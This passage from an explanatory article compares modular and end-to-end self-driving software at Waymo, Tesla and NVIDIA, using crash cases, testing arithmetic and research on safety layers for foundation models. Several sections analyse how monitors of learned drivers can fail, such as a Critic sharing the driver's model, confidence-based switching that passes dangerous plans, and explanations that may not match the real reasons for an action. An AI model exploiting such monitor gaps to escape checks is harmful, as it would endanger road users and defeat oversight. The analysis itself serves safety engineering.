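| Detector | Share of all objects it finds | Share of objects in the car's path it finds |
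|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 99% |

A team that aims for overall accuracy will pick A, which misses ten times as many of the objects the car could hit as B does. Training the system on how well it drives should favour B.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company used to prefer a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". One such value might be how close a car may pass to a cyclist when waiting would hold up the traffic behind. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports his remarks and says that Tesla then scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design. Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task and argues that this approach adapts more easily to new cities.

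Waymo partly agrees. It found that large numbers of specialised modules become impossible to maintain, and it now prefers a few large models that learn from data which information matters.

### Do the arguments hold?

Two crashes support the claim about lost information. In Tempe, the Uber car's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label, although those positions showed her crossing the road. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's software reduced a complicated collision to "side impact" and chose its next move based on that label. But the labels also helped investigators reconstruct what went wrong. If a single network had been driving, investigators might have had only the sensor data and the trajectory, and would have had to infer what happened in between.

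Modular interfaces can also carry more information than these did. The National Academies recommend that every learned component output an estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a detector gives a 98% chance that an object is a plastic bag and a 2% chance that it is a crouching child. If the interface passes on only the more likely label, the car drives over the object, but with both probabilities the planner can slow down until the camera gets a better view.

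The argument about separate goals is strongest when the requirements are badly chosen. An engineer who derived the detector's requirement from the hazard of hitting someone would measure how well it detects objects in the car's path, and would also choose B.

End-to-end training has a similar weakness because, according to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reduce mistakes in common cases even when this causes more in rare ones. Suppose 1 training example in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road. If a model that failed on all of these examples learns to handle them all, its average score rises by only 0.001%. If it also does 0.01% worse elsewhere, its average falls. Developers can give rare cases more weight, but first they have to identify the dangerous ones, which is a form of hazard analysis.

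The case for modules rests on component requirements, readable intermediate results and local testing. The argument from component requirements is weaker when the modules are learned, because, as the National Academies point out, a learned component's specification is effectively its set of training examples. Dividing the perception system into eight such components therefore leaves engineers with eight sets of training examples to specify. The National Academies recommend that each component also have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but nobody can fully confirm such a detector's accuracy before deployment.

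Local testing can save a lot of work. Suppose a car must handle 20 road layouts, 5 kinds of weather, 4 levels of light and 10 types of road user, and testers want 300 clean trials of each combination.

- A single network faces 4,000 combinations, or 1.2 million trials.
- A separate perception module doesn't depend much on the road layout, so it needs 200 combinations. If the planner depends only on the layout and the type of road user, it also needs 200, which makes 120,000 trials in all.

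The saving depends on the interface passing on everything that matters. Rain blurs images and also makes roads slippery, so the planner needs tests in each kind of weather too, which raises the total to 360,000. Engineers would still have to test the assembled car, because learned modules can depend on each other in ways that the interface doesn't show.

Testers can also run a perception module on recorded data, because its output does not affect what the sensors record next. Replays can understate a planner's errors, because its decisions change where the car goes. If a planner steers 10 cm too far to the right every half-second, the car could be 2 metres off course after 10 seconds on a real road. In a replay, each new image still comes from the original path, so the error never appears to exceed 10 cm. Waymo therefore considers replays insufficient and uses simulations in which the other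 traffic reacts to the car. A modular planner needs such simulations as much as a single network does.

### What simulations and crash records show

These companies have published no results comparing a modular driver with an end-to-end one on the same roads. The simulated tests by Bansal and colleagues support adding an outer safety layer to a learned driver, but they don't show whether a modular driver would have missed fewer obstacles in the first place.

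Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims that, over more than 100 million miles on real roads, the company's cars had more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The figure covers the whole service, including lidar, detailed maps, remote staff and the choice of where to operate, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't isolate the effect of the software's structure.

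*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) links NVIDIA's software to the Mercedes-Benz CLA's award as Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, out of 49 models tested. Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, rates the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash. It also tests functions such as automatic emergency braking, which NVIDIA lists among its rule-based functions. The award may therefore be better evidence for the conventional software than for the end-to-end driver.

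Comparing the two designs directly on the road would take a very long time. Suppose a modular fleet has one serious crash every 5 million miles and an end-to-end fleet has one every 10 million. Each fleet would have to drive about 230 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is comparable to the roughly 200 million miles Waymo reports for its entire driverless history. Both fleets would also have to keep their software and conditions stable throughout.

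### Joint training with readable outputs

Waymo's current design combines features of modular and end-to-end design. One part of its model merges camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model, uses broad general knowledge to interpret images and handle unusual scenes. A third uses the results to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

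These parts exchange embeddings and readable outputs. Embeddings are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself, so they can carry details that no engineer thought to include. The readable outputs include objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. During training, a program measures the error in the final output and works backwards through every part, adjusting each one to reduce that error. The perception part can therefore learn to provide information useful for planning, while engineers can still inspect the list of objects.

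The list may not fully explain the trajectory, because the trajectory also depends on the embeddings. The car might slow down for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or ignore one who is on it. Engineers can look for such mismatches by moving the pedestrian in a simulation and checking whether the list and the trajectory both change as they should. Similarly, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo produces a written chain of reasoning as it drives, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the car acted for that reason.

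The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate it. Safety evidence has to come from the student models, which may make mistakes that the larger model doesn't.

Waymo also uses its foundation model to build both the simulator that tests the driver and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But if the foundation model represents a hazard poorly, the driver may miss it, the simulator may rarely generate it and the Critic may not recognise it. This is the common-cause failure that can occur when a component and its monitor share a pretrained model.

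On the road, a separate validation layer in Waymo's system checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent and non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the layer is needed because even the best AI models still hallucinate.

However, the validation layer also uses AI, and in Waymo's 2025 description the foundation model produces some of the signals for validation. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the layer also detects obstacles independently. If it relied entirely on the driver's list of objects, it would approve a trajectory through a pedestrian missing from that list.

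### A learned driver beside a conventional one

NVIDIA runs two complete sets of driving software, or "stacks", in the same car. One is a conventional stack, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified perception and planning. The other runs Alpamayo, which chief executive Jensen Huang called "trained end-to-end, literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). NVIDIA assigns the core driving to the end-to-end stack and uses the conventional one for redundancy and guardrails. The software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a human driver must still supervise it. NVIDIA also pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" for robotaxis, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

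With two stacks, the car needs a rule for deciding which one is in control. In a talk that TechInformed reported, Huang said that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". NVIDIA's product page confirms the two stacks but doesn't give the rule, so it is unclear how the evaluator measures confidence.

The answer matters because a Simplex switch checks whether the fallback could still recover, however confident the AI is. If the learned driver plans 100 dangerous trajectories and has low confidence in 90 of them, a switch that relies only on that confidence lets the other 10 through. The conventional stack can stop those 10 only if it also intervenes when the learned driver's confidence is high. It may well do so, since NVIDIA lists perception and automatic emergency braking among the rule-based guardrails in its Halos safety software.

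Huang's rule also puts the simpler stack in control in the situations that are hardest for the learned driver. If a police officer waves cars onto the wrong side of the road to pass an accident, for example, a conventional planner may have no rule to follow, and the best it can do is stop. Stopping is adequate only if the car can wait there safely, and stalled robotaxis have already blocked roads in San Francisco and Wuhan.

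### Requirements at the outer boundary

Engineers can also treat an end-to-end network as one component and put a safety boundary around it. Bansal and colleagues designed their safety layer to work with any AI driver that proposes actions, whatever its internal structure. They assume that all the driving functions feed into a single plan or command, where the layer can intervene.

Some component requirements then disappear, because the network has no output on which to test them:

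| Requirement | Separate modules | One network inside a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | Testers measure the detector | Disappears, unless the network also reports pedestrians |
| Predict a cyclist's position two seconds ahead | Testers measure the prediction module | Disappears, unless the network also reports predictions |
| Deliver a new trajectory every 0.1 seconds | Applies to the planner | Applies to the network |
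| Never plan to brake or turn harder than the tyres allow | Applies to the planner | Applies to the network, and a checker can enforce it |
| Stop before a crossing if anyone is on it | Applies to the whole car | Applies to the whole car |
| Operate only in the stated conditions | Each module has its own operating domain | One domain covers everything the sensors may receive |

Requirements for training data also still apply, but developers have to organise them differently. The National Academies suggest a catalogue of driving situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, with data and an accuracy target for each. For a single network, such targets can partly replace component requirements. They show which situations the car handles badly, but not whether it failed to see, predict or plan.

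The outer checker can enforce a requirement only if it knows the relevant facts about the road:

| Check on the trajectory | What the checker must know | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| The car can physically follow it | Speed and grip | Wheel sensors, with a cautious estimate of grip |
| It stays on the road | Position and road edges | Satellite navigation and a map, if the map is up to date |
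| It does not hit anything | Positions of solid objects | Lidar and a conventional algorithm, for objects large enough to detect |
| It stops at red lights | Which light applies and its colour | Usually a learned vision model |
| It gives way to someone about to cross | Who is there and what they intend | Learned vision and prediction |

The first three checks can rely largely on conventional engineering. For the last two, the checker needs much the same abilities as the driver it checks. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer, for example, detects obstacles but doesn't classify them, so it can keep a car from hitting a stationary lorry but cannot recognise that a person at the kerb is waiting to cross.

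The National Academies describe a related problem with operating domains. A car approved only for clear weather needs a fog detector. If the detector is also learned, its errors can let the car drive in conditions where nobody has shown it to be safe.

A single network also makes it harder for the checker to use information from the AI. Synergistic Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, lets the checker use the AI's lane detection only if faults cannot spread between lane detection and obstacle detection. A network with no separate lane detector cannot meet that condition, so the checker has to detect the lanes itself or stop more often for obstacles that are not in the car's path.

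### General-purpose models in physical systems

A driving network does only one job, though in an open-ended environment. Foundation models learn from very broad data and can do many jobs, and developers have begun to use them in cars, drones and robots. In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose models before use a remote technical prospect. For many open-ended tasks, they write, it is "difficult even to specify" what verification would mean.

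They propose writing requirements for the model's role in the system instead. Suppose a drone uses a foundation model to choose an emergency landing site. The model could produce text about almost anything, but the interface accepts only map coordinates, a level of uncertainty and a time, or the answer "no site found". Engineers can then require that the answer arrive within 10 seconds, that the site be within 200 metres, and that the ground slope by less than 5 degrees. A conventional program can check all three before the drone descends.

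Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The model proposes a site, and other components decide whether the drone may land there. In other tasks, the model could supply evidence with its answer, such as a proof that a translated program behaves like the original. A small, trusted checker would verify the proof, so nobody would have to trust the model.

These requirements leave out cases that nobody has thought of, and handling such cases is much of the reason for using a foundation model. "Select a safe landing site" also means avoiding a school playground just before break, and engineers cannot list every consideration of that kind. Similarly, limits on a household robot's speed and force can prevent it from crushing a hand while it tidies the kitchen, but they don't stop it from putting bleach in a drinks bottle. Engineers can add a rule against that only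 once they think of it.

Car companies give these models different amounts of authority. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive by themselves, so its model supplies hints to a faster system. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Engineers could test this role by counting missed and unnecessary diversions in a set of unusual scenes. NVIDIA lets Alpamayo drive, although the conventional stack limits its authority. This is a larger role than the assisting one that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

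The agenda itself is a set of proposals, but it cites several systems that researchers have built:

- TARGET uses a foundation model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language. A program checks the translation and turns it into simulated driving tests.
- SAFE builds simulated tests from the text and sketches in accident reports.
- NeuroSymLand turns a drone's camera data into statements with probabilities attached, and a separate reasoning system uses these to assess landing sites.
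- Other researchers have verified safety properties of a neural controller for emergency braking, together with a mathematical model of the car.

In the first two examples, the foundation model is used before the car is on the road, so a mistake is more likely to produce a bad test than a crash. The braking controller acts on the vehicle, but it has one narrow job with a property that researchers can state mathematically. These examples therefore support using foundation models as engineering tools and verifying narrow controllers more than they support letting a general-purpose model control a machine.

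The checks also depend on an accurate description of the world. If a foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the list of objects, a planner can prove that the car will stay 2 metres from everything on the list, but the car could still hit the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to carry the evidence and uncertainty behind each item, but preserving that information from the sensors to the final decision is still an open problem.

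They suggest beginning with tasks where a program can check the model's answer, then combining such checks across whole systems, and only later trying to verify foundation models directly, starting with small models and restricted domains. They regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose behaviour as a long-term challenge, but do not think deployment has to wait for it where the rest of the system can establish safety.
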